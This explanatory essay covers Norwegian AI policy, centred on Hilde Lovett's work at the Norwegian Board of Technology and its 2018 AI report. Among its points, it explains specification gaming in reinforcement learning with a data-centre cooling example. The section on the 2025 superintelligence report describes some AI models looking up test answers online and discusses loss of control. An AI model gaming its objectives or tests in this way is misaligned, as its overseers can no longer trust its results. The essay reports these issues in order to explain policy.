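# Hilde Lovett's work on artificial intelligence and autonomy at the Norwegian Board of Technology

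## Who is Hilde Lovett, and what does the Norwegian Board of Technology do?

Hilde Lovett is a Norwegian computer scientist and a former project manager at the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet), a small public body that advises parliament, the Storting, on new technology. She is the first-named author of the Board's 2018 report on artificial intelligence, which called for a national strategy. She now works at the Norwegian Directorate of Health.

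She came to policy work from research. According to *Hilde Lovett*, a profile from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), she studied computer science and technology management, and was a researcher and research manager at the Norwegian Computing Center and the telecommunications company Telenor. dblp's *Hilde Lovett*, a computer science bibliography entry, lists three of her papers. The first (1995) is about designing user interfaces around users' tasks, and the second (1996) is about on-demand regional television over the internet. The third (2017), which has 17 authors, is about self-learning technology in the homes of older people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. None of the three titles is about machine-learning methods themselves, so it seems fair to think of her as someone who assesses and explains AI more than someone who invents it.

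At the Board she managed projects on technology assessment and health. Her exact dates there are unclear, but her slides for two talks, *Helse- og velferdsteknologi* (2019) and *Hva er maskinlæring?* (2020), carry the Board's web address. By October 2024 she was speaking for the Directorate of Health, according to the programme in its *Innspillsmøte om kvalitetssikring av KI* (2024). At the Directorate she has managed a project on the framework for AI in health and care services, and she belongs to the OECD's Expert Group on Health. Her OECD profile gives her title as senior adviser, while her own slides from January 2026, *Offentlig KI-tjeneste for målrettede helseråd*, give it as "spesialrådgiver" (special adviser). The slides set out a plan for a public AI service that would give people in Norway tailored health advice, partly because many already ask international AI assistants health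 questions at their own risk.

### The Board and its mandate

Technology assessment is the study of what a technology may do to society, meant to inform political decisions and public debate. A technology's consequences are hard to foresee until it is in use, when it has become extremely hard to control or change. Langfeldt, Ramberg and Tømte (2011) describe this dilemma in *Evaluering av Teknologirådet*, an external evaluation of the Board. They report that the Board responded by presenting both the opportunities and the risks of new technologies and by using several methods to find them. This approach rests on an assumption the Board stated in a 2007 memo, that people have choices about technology and need broad knowledge to choose well.

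The Storting raised the idea of a Norwegian board in 1996, while considering a report on information technology policy. Members pointed to the Danish Board of Technology as a model. The government set up the Norwegian board in 1999, and a political dispute over it soon followed. In 2000 a new government moved responsibility for the Board to the trade ministry, which proposed new statutes and a move to Trondheim. The Storting wanted to consider the matter separately and did not settle it until April 2002. The secretariat stayed in Oslo, the Board gained five members with backgrounds in technology or natural science, and the new statutes stood. The dispute delayed the Board's work, and the secretariat did not have a permanent head until January 2003.

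Under its first statutes, from 1999, the Board had to "assess" technological development. Since November 2000, it has also had to take a stand on the challenges and opportunities of new technology and propose measures. The Board is therefore following its statutes when a report covers opportunities, then challenges, then recommendations, regardless of the writers' own views.

The government appoints the board's 15 members for terms of up to four years and can reappoint them once. In 2011, seven members came from universities and research institutes and five from business; the other two were a student and a journalist. The fifteenth seat was empty because its holder had stepped down after winning election to the Storting in 2009, as sitting politicians cannot be members. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, an October 2012 overview from EPTA, the European network of such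 bodies, explains this rule with the principle that one should not give advice to oneself. By contrast, Finland's equivalent is a committee of 17 members of parliament, and in Denmark, at the time of the 2011 evaluation, up to nine members of parliament could sit on a council of representatives attached to the Danish board.

The Board's advice is not binding, and neither the Storting nor the government has to respond to it. The Board's only formal tie to the Storting is a statutory duty to communicate its results there. It is free to choose its own topics and methods. A ministry funds it, but the Research Council of Norway supervises it, and the evaluators found that the basic grant came as a lump sum without instructions. The Board is small, with eight permanent staff and a 2022 income of 11.5 million kroner, of which 10.9 million came from the ministry (Teknologirådet, 2023).

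### From topic to report

The most detailed descriptions of the Board's working method date from 2011 and 2012, some years before the AI report. The method described in the 2022 annual report has the same main elements, so the Board probably worked in much the same way in 2018.

Every second year, the Board calls for project ideas. Proposals can come from research institutes, companies, public agencies, politicians, private individuals, and the Board's own members and staff. In 2010, members also invited people of their choice to ten "idea lunches" with the project managers. The secretariat then draws up a list of 50 to 100 short descriptions, from which the Board picks about 20 for closer study. The secretariat evaluates these for societal importance, technological content, political interest and what the Board could add, and informally sounds out members of parliament. The Board makes the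 final choice at a workshop near the end of the year. The 2010 round produced 74 proposals and nine projects. The Board also keeps some capacity free so that it can start a project between rounds if something unexpected turns up.

Each project gets a project manager from the secretariat and, usually, an expert group. The secretariat recruits the experts and looks for people from different institutions and fields with different interests in the matter. It uses "expert" broadly, so a disabled person with relevant experience can qualify as well as a professor. At least one Board member normally takes part. The group meets four to eight times (accounts differ a little) over 4 to 12 months.

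The project manager runs the process and, according to EPTA, does most of the writing. The experts comment on drafts and suggest changes. Much of the work is agreeing on content and wording, and experts told Langfeldt and colleagues that the secretariat was good at finding wording everyone could support, even where they had not expected to find any. It does not always succeed. A project on carbon funds produced two reports. The whole group supported the recommendations in the report on a fund for climate technology, but in the report on a fund for emission cuts, the secretariat had to settle for listing the arguments for and against each option.

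The Board normally lets the expert group decide the conclusions and recommendations. Board members hear about the work as it proceeds and can discuss it, but they cannot overrule the group if they dislike the result. No such disagreement had occurred by 2011, though the Board had considered the possibility and prepared a memo on the division of roles in 2008.

Some projects also use other methods. At an open hearing, affected parties respond to draft recommendations late in the project. In scenario workshops, participants discuss alternative futures, and focus groups bring together seven to ten people who know the topic. The most distinctive method is the lay conference, which was borrowed from Denmark. Citizens with no special knowledge of a subject spend three days on it and then advise decision-makers.

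At the end of a project, the Board publishes a free report. It often also publishes a four-page summary with recommendations in *Fra rådet til tinget* ("From the Board to the Storting"), a series for the Storting. Staff present the results to the relevant standing committee and often hold an open meeting in parliament as well. They tend to approach the government afterwards, and they use the press to reach everyone else.

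### The 2011 evaluation

The trade ministry commissioned the first external evaluation of the Board from NIFU, a Nordic research institute for innovation and education, which delivered it in September 2011. The evaluators reviewed the Board's documents from its first decade, asked it for a self-assessment, interviewed 39 people, searched a database of Norwegian newspapers, and compared the Board with its Danish and Finnish counterparts.

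They rated the Board highly on capacity, competence and quality, and described the secretariat as credible and good at putting issues on the agenda. Their main example was nanotechnology, on which the Board had given well-grounded advice before the media took an interest. They also credited the Board with some influence on policy, including the government's decision to create a national health portal.

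Sixteen of the evaluation's 39 interviewees were members, staff or former chairs of the Board, and 14 of the 39 were on a list of names that the Board had supplied. The evaluators also acknowledged that they could not measure the Board's effects, because they would have had to rule out every other cause of a given decision. The evaluation is decent evidence that people who dealt with the Board thought well of it, but rather weaker evidence that the Board changed Norwegian policy.

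The criticisms are more specific, and several rest on verifiable counts. The most serious concerned the Storting, the Board's main audience. Langfeldt and colleagues wrote that the Board was less well established there than one would expect of a parliamentary body of this kind. Since 2001 it had published 27 issues of its newsletter for parliament, while the Danish board had published 130. Langfeldt and colleagues also interviewed four members of parliament who had dealt with the Board. One said that few people outside its closest circle knew of it. Another thought it needed a greater presence at the Storting if it wanted more influence, and admitted that politicians too seldom asked it for help.

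The Board's statutes require it to emphasise methods that bring lay people's judgement directly into its assessments, but it had held only three lay conferences, the last in 2003. Of its 25 projects from 2007 to 2011, 19 used expert groups and five had some lay involvement. The evaluators attributed the limited lay involvement mainly to a lack of money. The basic grant stayed at about 6 million kroner from 2000 to 2008 and then rose to 7 million, which was not enough to keep up with inflation. Salaries rose from 35 per cent of the budget in 2001 to 60 per cent in 2010. Over roughly the same period, the number of projects under way in a year grew from 5 to 17, which made it hard to fit in a three-day conference.

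The evaluators also raised a doubt about consensus. Some interviewees thought unanimous advice gave the Board its credibility, but others worried that members with unusual views would keep quiet, or that the Board would avoid topics on which it was badly split. The evaluators recommended that the Board build closer links with parliament and other institutions, find new ways to involve citizens, and consider whether fewer, larger projects would serve it better.

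In its annual report for 2011, Teknologirådet summarized these findings as showing that it worked well and should become stronger, which is accurate but incomplete. Tekna, an association of Norwegian engineers and scientists, was more critical in its response to the evaluation. It considered the range of topics too broad and the communication effort out of proportion to the visibility it produced.

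Some of this has changed since the evaluation. By 2022 the Board was the secretariat for a technology group in the Storting, and it arranged five meetings with the group that year. It has also returned to lay participation, specifically on AI. Its publication list includes a 2025 workshop in which 26 citizens discussed AI in public services. It is unclear whether the evaluation caused either change. Because the evaluation came seven years before the AI report, it offers some evidence about the institution behind the report but can't be used to judge the report's quality.

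### Who wrote the 2018 report

The AI report is *Kunstig Intelligens* (2018), which the Board calls *Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities, Challenges and a Plan for Norway* in English. The catalogue of Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, lists seven authors in the order Lovett, Nassehi, Fosse, Hatlen, Madsen, Melberg and Riegler. It gives only initials for their first names, and no roles. Hatlen is presumably Siri Hatlen, who became chair of the Board in 2012, which would fit the custom of having a Board member in each expert group. Lovett and Nassehi come first, out of alphabetical order, and the other five follow alphabetically. This may mean that Lovett, and perhaps Nassehi, did more of the work than the rest, but that is a guess based only on the order of the names.

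The report is very weak evidence of whether Lovett agreed with its recommendations, because it would probably read much the same if she had privately disagreed with one of them. The Board chose the topic, and its statutes required proposals. By its usual procedure, the expert group would have decided what those proposals were, while the project manager's job was to find wording that all of them could accept. A recommendation may be in the text because Lovett believed in it, because two of the others insisted on it, or because it was the version nobody objected to.

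If the project manager does most of the writing, some of the report may well be Lovett's own work. The choice of examples and the explanations of the technology plausibly owe more to whoever wrote the text than the recommendations do. But this is an inference from how the Board usually worked, and we can't use it to attribute any particular sentence to her.

Her talks are better evidence of her own views, since she gave them alone and only her name is on the slides. But they are not purely personal opinion, because she was speaking for her employer, and both the 2019 and 2020 talks open with an introduction to the Board. It is reasonable to credit the 2018 report to Lovett and her colleagues jointly, the talks to Lovett as the speaker, and publications that do not name her to the Board.

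## How did Lovett explain machine learning and its risks to society?

Lovett divided machine learning into three kinds and named hazards for each. Her fullest account is in the slides she showed at a University of Oslo seminar on 4 March 2020. Two of them cite the 2018 report as their source, so the slides are probably a fair guide to the report's explanation. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Artificial Intelligence*, a short web summary of the report, starts from the same point, that machines can now learn to interpret text, speech and images, so they can do advanced work that only people could do before, and do it faster and more cheaply.

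The title of the seminar talk ends with a promise to explain why "artificial intelligence" is not a suitable term. The slides don't give the reason, though Lovett may well have given it aloud. She still used the term as the heading of one of her first slides, above a description of machines that do what people can do, but faster, cheaper and better.

Lovett gave three reasons why machine learning had taken off: huge amounts of data, more computing power, and better algorithms, especially deep neural networks. In her 2019 talk on health technology, she marked the algorithms as the most important of these. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another. A "deep" network has many layers. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the output is right often enough. As an example, Lovett used a well-known puzzle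 in which photographs of chihuahuas and muffins look alike. Writing rules to separate the two would be very hard, but a network can learn the difference from examples.

### Three kinds of learning

Supervised learning uses data that come with the right answers, such as labeled photographs or records of old loans that show whether the borrower repaid. The program produces an answer for each example, compares it with the right one, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough rounds it can give useful answers for new cases. In 2020 Lovett called this the most important kind of learning. Her examples were interpreting images, speech and text, and predicting avalanches, loans and house prices.

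Lovett warned that the program reproduces any bias in its data and can become prejudiced. This follows from the method, because the program is judged only by how closely its answers match the labels. If a bank's staff used to turn down applicants from one part of town more often than their finances justified, a program trained on those decisions will score higher by copying the staff than by being fairer.

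In unsupervised learning, the program gets data without answers and looks for patterns, for example by grouping similar cases. Lovett summed up its everyday use, personalisation, as the question "who resembles me?" and used Netflix as her example. A streaming service can treat each viewer as a list of films watched, find other viewers with similar lists, and suggest what those viewers liked. She listed online shopping, schools, medicine and dating as other areas that use personalisation.

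One of the two hazards she named here is the black-box problem, the difficulty of explaining how a learned system reached its result. Her 2019 slides give two causes: deep neural networks are complicated, and their owners may keep the details secret for commercial or security reasons. She then asked how anyone could question a decision made this way, and whether people could take responsibility for it. Both causes apply equally to supervised learning, so her pairing of hazards with kinds of learning works better as a teaching device than as a strict classification.

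The other risk is that users become research subjects. The slide has no further explanation, but this probably means that a service learns by watching what people do, and often by trying different suggestions on different people. A medical researcher would have to inform the participants and ask for their consent, but a web shop usually does neither.

Reinforcement learning is used when the goal is known but the steps to reach it are not. The program tries different actions, receives a score for each result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Lovett gave the example of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which used the method to cut the cooling bill at Google's data centres by 40 per cent.

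The hazard, as she put it, is that such a system will "win at any price". The system needs no ambition for this to happen, because the score is its only standard. Her cooling example can illustrate this with invented numbers. An engineer tells a system to use as little energy for cooling as possible. The old routine uses 100 units of energy, a smarter routine uses 60, and switching the cooling off uses none. Switching it off gets the best score, and the servers overheat. The engineer then adds a penalty of 50 units for overheating. Switching the cooling off now scores 50, which is still lower than the smarter routine's 60. The system chooses the smarter routine, which the engineer wanted all along, only when the penalty is above 60. The system did not malfunction at any stage. The engineer first left overheating out of the goal and then set the penalty for it too low.

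Lovett also asked whether a system's goal should be to optimise for the individual or for the population. She had asked the same question in 2019 about the patient and society. A route planner has this problem too, since sending every driver down the quickest side street can fill it with traffic. Somebody has to decide whose benefit should count, because better engineering can't settle that, even when the engineer writes the goals down perfectly.

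Her second-to-last slide covered the White Paper on AI that the EU had just published. She noted that it proposed separate regulation for high-risk sectors such as health and transport, with requirements on skewed data, explanation, information to users, robustness, human involvement and responsibility. The requirements on data and explanation match her worries about bias and black boxes quite closely. They address her worry about badly chosen goals less closely, since robustness and human involvement would help only if the human noticed the problem in time.

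### Deliberate misuse

All of these hazards can arise even when everyone involved means well. Lovett covered malicious use on a separate slide, which starts with dual use, the idea that the same technology can serve good and bad purposes. She said AI is attractive to attackers because the systems are accurate, spread and scale quickly, and give the attacker anonymity and psychological distance from the victim.

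She then sorted the threats into three classes, which she credited to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Digital threats are more efficient attacks on computer systems. Physical threats involve hacking things such as cars, drones and pacemakers. Political threats are disinformation tailored to the person who receives it.

### Consequences for Norway

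On a slide about what this meant for Norwegians, Lovett listed a possible doubling of economic growth, 850,000 jobs greatly changed, and automated decisions about people. The growth claim is large and has no source on the slide. Doubling annual growth from 1.5 to 3 per cent, for example, would make an economy about 81 per cent bigger after 20 years, instead of about 35 per cent.

The jobs figure has no source there either, but it very likely comes from the OECD. A table on the Norwegian government's website, Regjeringen.no, puts 5.7 per cent of Norwegian jobs at high risk of automation and another 25.7 per cent at significant risk of changed tasks. *Skaper digitalisering økt ulikhet?*, from the Norwegian Academy of Technological Sciences (NTVA), gives the high-risk share as six per cent and cites a 2018 OECD study by Nedelkoska and Quintini. The two shares in the table add up to 31.4 per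 cent, or about 848,000 of the roughly 2.7 million people in work in Norway in 2018.

If this reconstruction is right, the 850,000 combines about 154,000 jobs that machines might largely take over with about 694,000 that would continue with different tasks, so it would be a mistake to read the whole figure as jobs lost. "Greatly changed" describes the larger group fairly but understates the possible effect on the smaller one. The OECD also separated the two groups. In the Nordic Labour Journal's *OECD*, Mark Keese, who headed the organisation's work on skills and employability, says that 14 per cent of jobs across the OECD are at high risk and a further 32 per cent are due to change radically.

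According to NTVA, Norway's high-risk share is low mainly because the country had already automated more than most, which left fewer routine jobs to replace. In Slovakia the share was 33 per cent. Losing the high-risk jobs need not reduce total employment. *Norway's new jobs in the wake of the digital revolution*, by NHO, the main Norwegian employers' organisation, estimates that automation removed between 166,000 and 200,000 jobs from 2009 to 2014, while new ones appeared at a similar rate. Even the lower figure is more than the 154,000 in the high-risk group.

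Lovett herself emphasised change. In *Wanted*, the Norwegian Board of Technology's article on AI skills, she predicts that machine learning will become a very important ingredient in most jobs, well beyond 31 per cent. Later evidence fits this emphasis fairly well so far. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) cites OECD findings that the occupations at highest risk of automation account for 27 per cent of employment on average, but that employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI.

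Lovett described automated decisions with the word "matteødeleggelsesvåpen", a Norwegian version of "weapons of math destruction", the title of a 2016 book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil about harmful scoring systems. Such decisions can involve both bias and black boxes, two of Lovett's worries, since a person whom a biased system turns down for a loan may have no way to find out why. In its summary of the 2018 report, the Board also warns that AI may affect citizens' rights and increase inequality. Biased decisions could plausibly increase inequality, as could uneven effects on jobs. Lovett ended her slide by calling for a strategy on skills, data and responsible development.

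### What the Board added later

Large language models changed the Norwegian Board of Technology's view of AI. In 2023 the Board started a new project because the field had moved very quickly since the 2018 report. It described the models as general, easy to use, and too complex for their developers to anticipate everything they might do. It also warned that they have no concept of truth and can produce convincing falsehoods. Lovett's slides contain neither warning, unsurprisingly, since each system she described did one fairly narrow task.

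The 2024 report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and sound) updated several of the earlier concerns. The Norwegian Board of Technology now expected the technology to affect knowledge workers and creative professions, whereas earlier information technology had mostly affected manual and rule-based jobs. Disinformation now included convincing fake audio and video that anyone could make, as well as messages tailored to individuals. Four of the report's 12 recommendations address disinformation: labelling rules for AI-generated content, cross-party rules for election campaigns, more fact-checking, and a national body to identify foreign influence campaigns.

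The 2024 report gave more weight to the power of the largest technology companies, which had come to control how the technology is designed. Lovett had touched on this in 2019, when she asked whether Norwegians would share their data for the common good or for Google, but the new concern was about the models rather than the data.

Loss of control is a more substantial addition. In slides from 2024, *Generativ kunstig intelligens og offentlig sektor*, the Board's director, Tore Tennøe, warned that AI can be unpredictable and have goals and values other than ours. A year later, in *Tech Trends for the Norwegian Parliament 2025*, the Board told politicians that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at about human level across most tasks, might be only a few years away.

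In December 2025 the Board and NIM, Norway's national human rights institution, published a report on superintelligence, or machine intelligence beyond the human level. Hanne Sofie Lindahl and Joakim Valevatn led the work at the Board. Teknologirådet and NIM (2025) present four scenarios for 2030, in which companies, states, a global body or nobody controls the technology, and examine what happens to human rights in each. The Norwegian Board of Technology's English summary, *Superintelligence, power and human rights*, concludes that rights are weaker when no responsible actor with legal obligations is in control. State control is also dangerous, because a government with superintelligence might become too strong for parliament, courts and citizens to hold in check.

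Some of the hazards Lovett described are recognisable in the 2025 report, with higher stakes. The report applies the black-box problem to the courts, which can't properly review a decision if nobody can reconstruct its basis. "Win at any price" reappears as the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI act on goals that match human interests. The report describes a study of nine AI models in which some looked up the answers to a test online instead of solving it. This failure is much like switching off the cooling, but the systems can now do far more.

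Lovett's slides don't cover the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. Teknologirådet and NIM treat it as a serious but disputed claim. They report the warnings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares alongside the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a normal technology whose spread will meet practical obstacles. They also argue that hype about superintelligence draws attention away from more immediate problems. They take control seriously because the consequences would be severe if people lost control of increasingly autonomous systems, even though superintelligence isn't certain.

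The government has since taken up the extreme scenarios. On 13 November 2026 it announced an expert group on AI and national security in a press release from the digitalisation ministry (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*). The group has eight members (Teige, 2026, *Norway Weighs AI Threats*) and must report by 1 March 2027. Olav Lysne, a professor at OsloMet who has led earlier state committees on digital vulnerability, leads the group. Its scenarios range from biological weapons to AI that is completely out of control (Jørgenrud, 2026, *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen*). Its advice will inform a new national AI strategy and a revised security strategy, both due in the first half of 2027 (Jørgenrud, 2026, *Lysne får hasteoppdrag om KI-trusler*).

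The Board's 2024 report had asked for a stronger, formal national capacity to analyse AI threats and develop risk scenarios. A temporary group partly meets that request, though it is unclear whether the Board's advice influenced its creation. Biological weapons would fit among the physical threats on Lovett's slide, though she didn't list them. AI out of control is harder to place, because all three of her classes assume a human attacker.

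## What did the 2018 report ask Norway to do, and what followed?

In the 2018 report, Lovett and colleagues mainly called for a national AI strategy, which Norway did not have at the time. They also made 14 proposals. In its summary, the Norwegian Board of Technology names three of their subjects: the expertise Norway needs, the use of personal data, and the kind of development society wants. The Board gave the most detail on expertise, in its article *Wanted*, which makes several recommendations on research and education. These recommendations are not numbered, so they may not match the 14 proposals one for one.

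By the time of the article, a newly appointed minister of digitalisation had announced that the government was working on a strategy. Tennøe, the Board's director, said Norway was far behind other countries but could now learn from the leaders.

### Research and education

The article was largely a complaint about the government's Long-Term Plan for research and higher education, which runs until 2028. According to the Norwegian Board of Technology, the plan mentioned AI mostly as an example of digitalisation. The European Commission, by comparison, wanted to add €1.5 billion in AI funding by 2020 and put at least €7 billion into two programmes between 2021 and 2027.

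Tennøe wanted Norway to give AI and machine learning a higher priority. He recommended focusing on fields where the country had good data and large needs: health, public services, sustainable energy and clean oceans.

The article also suggests "missions", ambitious but concrete projects that address a large social problem. Its example is a British plan to use AI to diagnose four kinds of cancer earlier, so that by 2030 another 22,000 people would survive for more than five years after diagnosis. Such a target appeals mainly because it is easy to check, but it needs careful wording. If someone will die of cancer in 2030 regardless of treatment, diagnosing them in 2024 instead of 2027 increases their survival after diagnosis from three years to six. Earlier diagnosis can therefore improve five-year survival without lengthening anyone's life. Lovett had described the same problem in machines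 given a badly chosen goal.

In the article, Lovett herself spoke about skills. She said the EU had clear expectations of Norway, and that Norwegian researchers would have to build up their expertise to be attractive partners. She wanted far more degree programmes to include an introduction to AI and machine learning, as the University of Bergen's medical programme did. If machine learning was going to matter in most jobs, as she thought, training more computer scientists would not be enough.

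She also recommended a free online course for everyone, like the one Finland launched in May 2018. Finland wanted one per cent of its population to complete the course in the first year, and had already reached that goal when the article appeared. In Norway, one per cent would have been about 53,000 people. Lovett argued for the course on civic more than economic grounds, saying that AI would affect people's lives and choices, so as many people as possible should understand its most important consequences.

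The boldest proposal, which the article credits to neither of them, is to turn higher education into a "streaming service". The reason was that the Board expected 850,000 jobs to change. Most students take a degree in their twenties and rely on it for about forty years. Under the proposal, they would return for further education throughout their careers. For example, a radiographer whose hospital buys image-reading software could take a three-week course on the errors it makes, without enrolling for another degree.

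The Board said this would require digital tools and new incentives. Lovett's example of an incentive was Singapore's SkillsFuture Credit, which by her account gives every citizen aged 25 to 65 more than 2,000 kroner a year for courses. The credit seems to have been a lump sum with later top-ups rather than a yearly payment. That amount might pay for a short course but not for time off work, which is probably the bigger obstacle for someone with a job and children, so Norway would have needed to offer more.

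### The strategy of January 2020

The government met the Board's main request in January 2020, when it published the Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. It was the country's first AI strategy, and Jørgenrud (2026) points out in *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt* that it came almost three years before ChatGPT. The strategy covered only the civilian sector and had no end date.

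The ministry chose health, seas and oceans, public administration, energy and mobility as priority sectors. Tennøe had asked for all of these except mobility. He had spoken of sustainable energy and clean oceans, while the ministry also counted oil and gas and the maritime industries among the fields where Norway could take the lead. The ministry mainly looked for existing strengths, whereas Tennøe had looked for large social needs and good data.

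The ministry agreed with Lovett that AI belonged in law and other professional degrees, but wrote only that universities "ought to evaluate" how to include it. It had started work on flexible further education and promised a white paper on lifelong learning. These plans are the closest match in the strategy's summary to the streaming service, and they are much more modest than restructuring higher education.

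The government made firmer promises in the section on data. It would make it easier to share data within and between the public and private sectors, and would look for rules that hindered useful AI. It would also set up an advisory body and a regulatory sandbox for data protection, in which organisations try out new systems with guidance from the regulator. The Board's summary gives only the topic of its own proposals here, the use of personal data, so it is hard to tell whether the Board wanted the sandbox.

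The two are also close on ethics. In his foreword Nikolai Astrup, the minister of digitalisation, asked who is responsible when an AI system makes a decision and how to keep the technology from reinforcing prejudice, which are roughly Lovett's worries about black boxes and bias. He answered with the principles of transparency, explainability and cautious testing. The Norwegian Government's *5 Trustworthy AI*, the strategy's chapter on ethics, links them to the high level of trust in Norwegian society, which the government wanted to preserve. Such principles can guide an agency that already wants to behave well, but they do much less to restrain one that doesn't unless a supervisory authority enforces them. The ministry did write that such authorities should oversee AI in their own fields.

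### Did the Board influence the strategy?

This overlap is weak evidence that the report influenced the ministry, because the ministry had other ways of reaching the same conclusions. The sectors are the clearest example. The Norwegian Government's chapter on research, *3 Developing and leveraging AI*, placed AI research within the priority areas of the government's own Long-Term Plan: seas and oceans, environment, environmentally friendly energy, health, public administration and civil protection. Anyone who started from that plan would have arrived at something like Tennøe's list without reading the 2018 report. The Board may well have used the same plan, or the same well-known facts about the Norwegian economy.

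Others besides the Board also wanted a strategy. According to the Board's article, the EU had strongly encouraged its members, as well as Norway and Switzerland, to produce national strategies by mid-2019. The ministry took its definition of AI from a European Commission expert group. Astrup wrote that he had met researchers, companies, public bodies, employers and unions, and he thanked everyone who had sent written input. Some of them probably asked for the same things as the Board.

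The strategy's foreword and summary don't mention the Board. Even a citation would show only that someone in the ministry had read the report, not that the report had changed anything. Better evidence would be an unusual idea that started with the Board and later appeared in government policy. The streaming service would have been a good example, but it isn't in the strategy's summary. Most likely, the report added some pressure for a strategy that Norway would have produced anyway, perhaps a little later.

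### The 2024 audit

Two months after the government published its strategy, Lovett was still calling for one in her Oslo talk. She may have reused an old slide, or she may have thought the new strategy fell short.

The best evidence on whether it fell short is the National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024). The auditors asked whether government agencies were using AI to improve their services and make them more efficient, whether the agencies followed ethical principles, and whether the digitalisation ministry's coordination encouraged responsible use.

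More than half of the agencies the auditors examined had no experience with AI. Agencies followed the ethical principles to varying degrees, and important conditions for wider use were missing. The auditors found the coordination weak and concluded that the ministry had not taken the active role it should have. They called this "unsatisfactory" and judged the overall effort insufficient given the government's own aim, stated in its 2020 strategy, of having world-class AI infrastructure.

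The finding about experience is a little ambiguous, because a small agency may have had no good use for the AI of the time and been sensible to avoid it. The coordination problems are harder to excuse. If each agency has to work out for itself what the law allows and what the ethical principles require, some will make mistakes and others will give up.

The auditors told the ministry to provide better digital infrastructure, shared solutions, good data and people with the right mix of skills. They also wanted it to clarify the law and make sure agencies understood the ethical principles in the same way. Four years later, Norway had a strategy but had not carried out enough of it, and it still needed to work on all three items on Lovett's slide: expertise, data and responsible development.

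In a related recommendation, the first in *Generative artificial intelligence in Norway*, the Norwegian Board of Technology proposes dividing oversight under the EU's AI regulation among several bodies, with one strong coordinator.

### Norwegian AI policy in 2026

The government has since spent a good deal of money. Ingul (2026) listed the results in a May speech, *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*. Marte Ingul, a state secretary (junior minister) in the digitalisation ministry, was promoting Norway to Japanese companies, so her account presents the government's record at its most favourable. She said Norway had six AI research centres with industry involvement, one of them devoted to trust. It also had a new supercomputer, Olivia, with 17 times the previous computing capacity, and a first national language model was on its way. The data protection authority was running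 a regulatory sandbox, as the 2020 strategy had promised.

Progress on data looks slower. Ingul called Norway's public data the country's most valuable untapped asset and said it was still locked in silos. A bill on data governance had gone to the Storting only four weeks earlier, more than six years after the government promised to make sharing easier.

According to Ingul, the biggest barrier was competence, ahead of technology and regulation. Lovett had argued the same, so this gives her education proposals some support in hindsight. It doesn't show that those proposals would have worked. A short online course teaches people roughly what machine learning is, but they would need to know much more to reorganise a tax office around it.

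Lovett wanted AI taught across the universities, and an official committee has at least taken up the subject. The Malthe-Sørenssen committee was appointed in March 2025 to analyse the opportunities and challenges that AI creates for higher education. The education ministry published the committee's report, Kunnskapsdepartementet's *NOU 2026* (2026), on 6 November. The committee's task was wider than Lovett's, because AI now affects how students learn every subject and she had mostly been concerned with teaching them about AI.

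Ingul also gave a target of 80 per cent of public organisations using AI in 2026 and all of them by 2030. She called it a target for services, but it counts organisations that use AI, so an office where three people occasionally ask a chatbot for help could presumably qualify. Several companies made a similar objection when the government asked for advice on its next strategy. Trygve Halvorsen, who heads the consultancy Accenture in Norway, wrote that the strategy should measure effects instead of use. Trond Eilertsen of the IT company Computas proposed that organisations expecting AI to save time should decide beforehand what to do with that time and check afterwards how it was used.

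Their comments are among the 216 submissions that Rognsvåg (2026) described on 3 December in *216 innspill til ny KI-strategi*. The government had asked how ambitious Norway should be, what it needed, and which measures should come first. Most respondents were concerned with ethical and responsible use of AI. The data protection authority asked for shared solutions and guidance on buying AI systems and assessing their risks, which is close to what the auditors recommended in 2024. Unions wanted employers to involve staff from the planning stage, and artists' organisations worried about copyright.

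Dependence on foreign suppliers has become a much larger issue. A working group at the university OsloMet thought it was probably unrealistic for Norway to develop its own versions of the most advanced AI models in the near future. It advised the government to secure access through agreements and to build up the ability to check, adjust and run critical systems in Norway.

Security has also become a higher priority since the 2020 strategy, which left out defence. Norway will make the safety of frontier AI its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commits the two countries to closer cooperation on computing power, defence, AI security and international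 governance.

### The call to close the Board

In October 2026, Stein Jacob Frisch called for the Board to be closed before it could damage Norway's industrial future. His opinion piece, *Teknologirådet bør legges ned* (Frisch, 2026), appeared on the technology site Digi.no. Frisch is a partner in a public relations firm and has worked closely with the data-centre industry for eight years. He objected to a new report in which the Board argued that data centres create less value than Norway's traditional power-intensive industries. He wrote that if the Board had existed in 1905, it would have opposed the industrial company Norsk Hydro, which foreign investors largely financed.

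Two industry bodies, Abelia and Norsk Datasenterindustri, also attacked the report, and a headline on the public broadcaster's website used the word "skremselsrapport", or "scare report" (Wilhelmsen and Andreassen, 2026, *Abelia og Norsk Datasenterindustri kritiserer Teknologirådet*). In a Computerworld commentary, *Teknologirådets rapport gir ikke grunnlag for datasenterstopp*, Haraldsen (2026) instead read the report as a criticism of the national data-centre strategy and a request for clear priorities.

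Frisch's best argument is about the Board's statistics, which were three years old. About two weeks after the report came out, Statistics Norway published new ones, which showed that value creation from data centres had risen by 41 per cent from 2023 to 2024 and was now just below that of power-intensive industry. Frisch concluded that this removed the whole basis for the Board's main finding.

The director, Tennøe, replied four days later in *Norge trenger teknologiråd* (2026). He pointed to Frisch's ties to the industry, which are relevant but don't make the figures wrong. He agreed that the gap had shrunk, but said that the other industries were still ahead and that value per unit of electricity was only one part of the assessment. Foreign companies own 90 per cent of the data centre capacity, and data centres hold more than half of the grid capacity that the national grid operator has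 reserved up to 2035. The Board wanted criteria for deciding which projects should get scarce power. Tennøe added that Norway needs data centres, and that the Storting had let in foreign capital under certain conditions after 1905.

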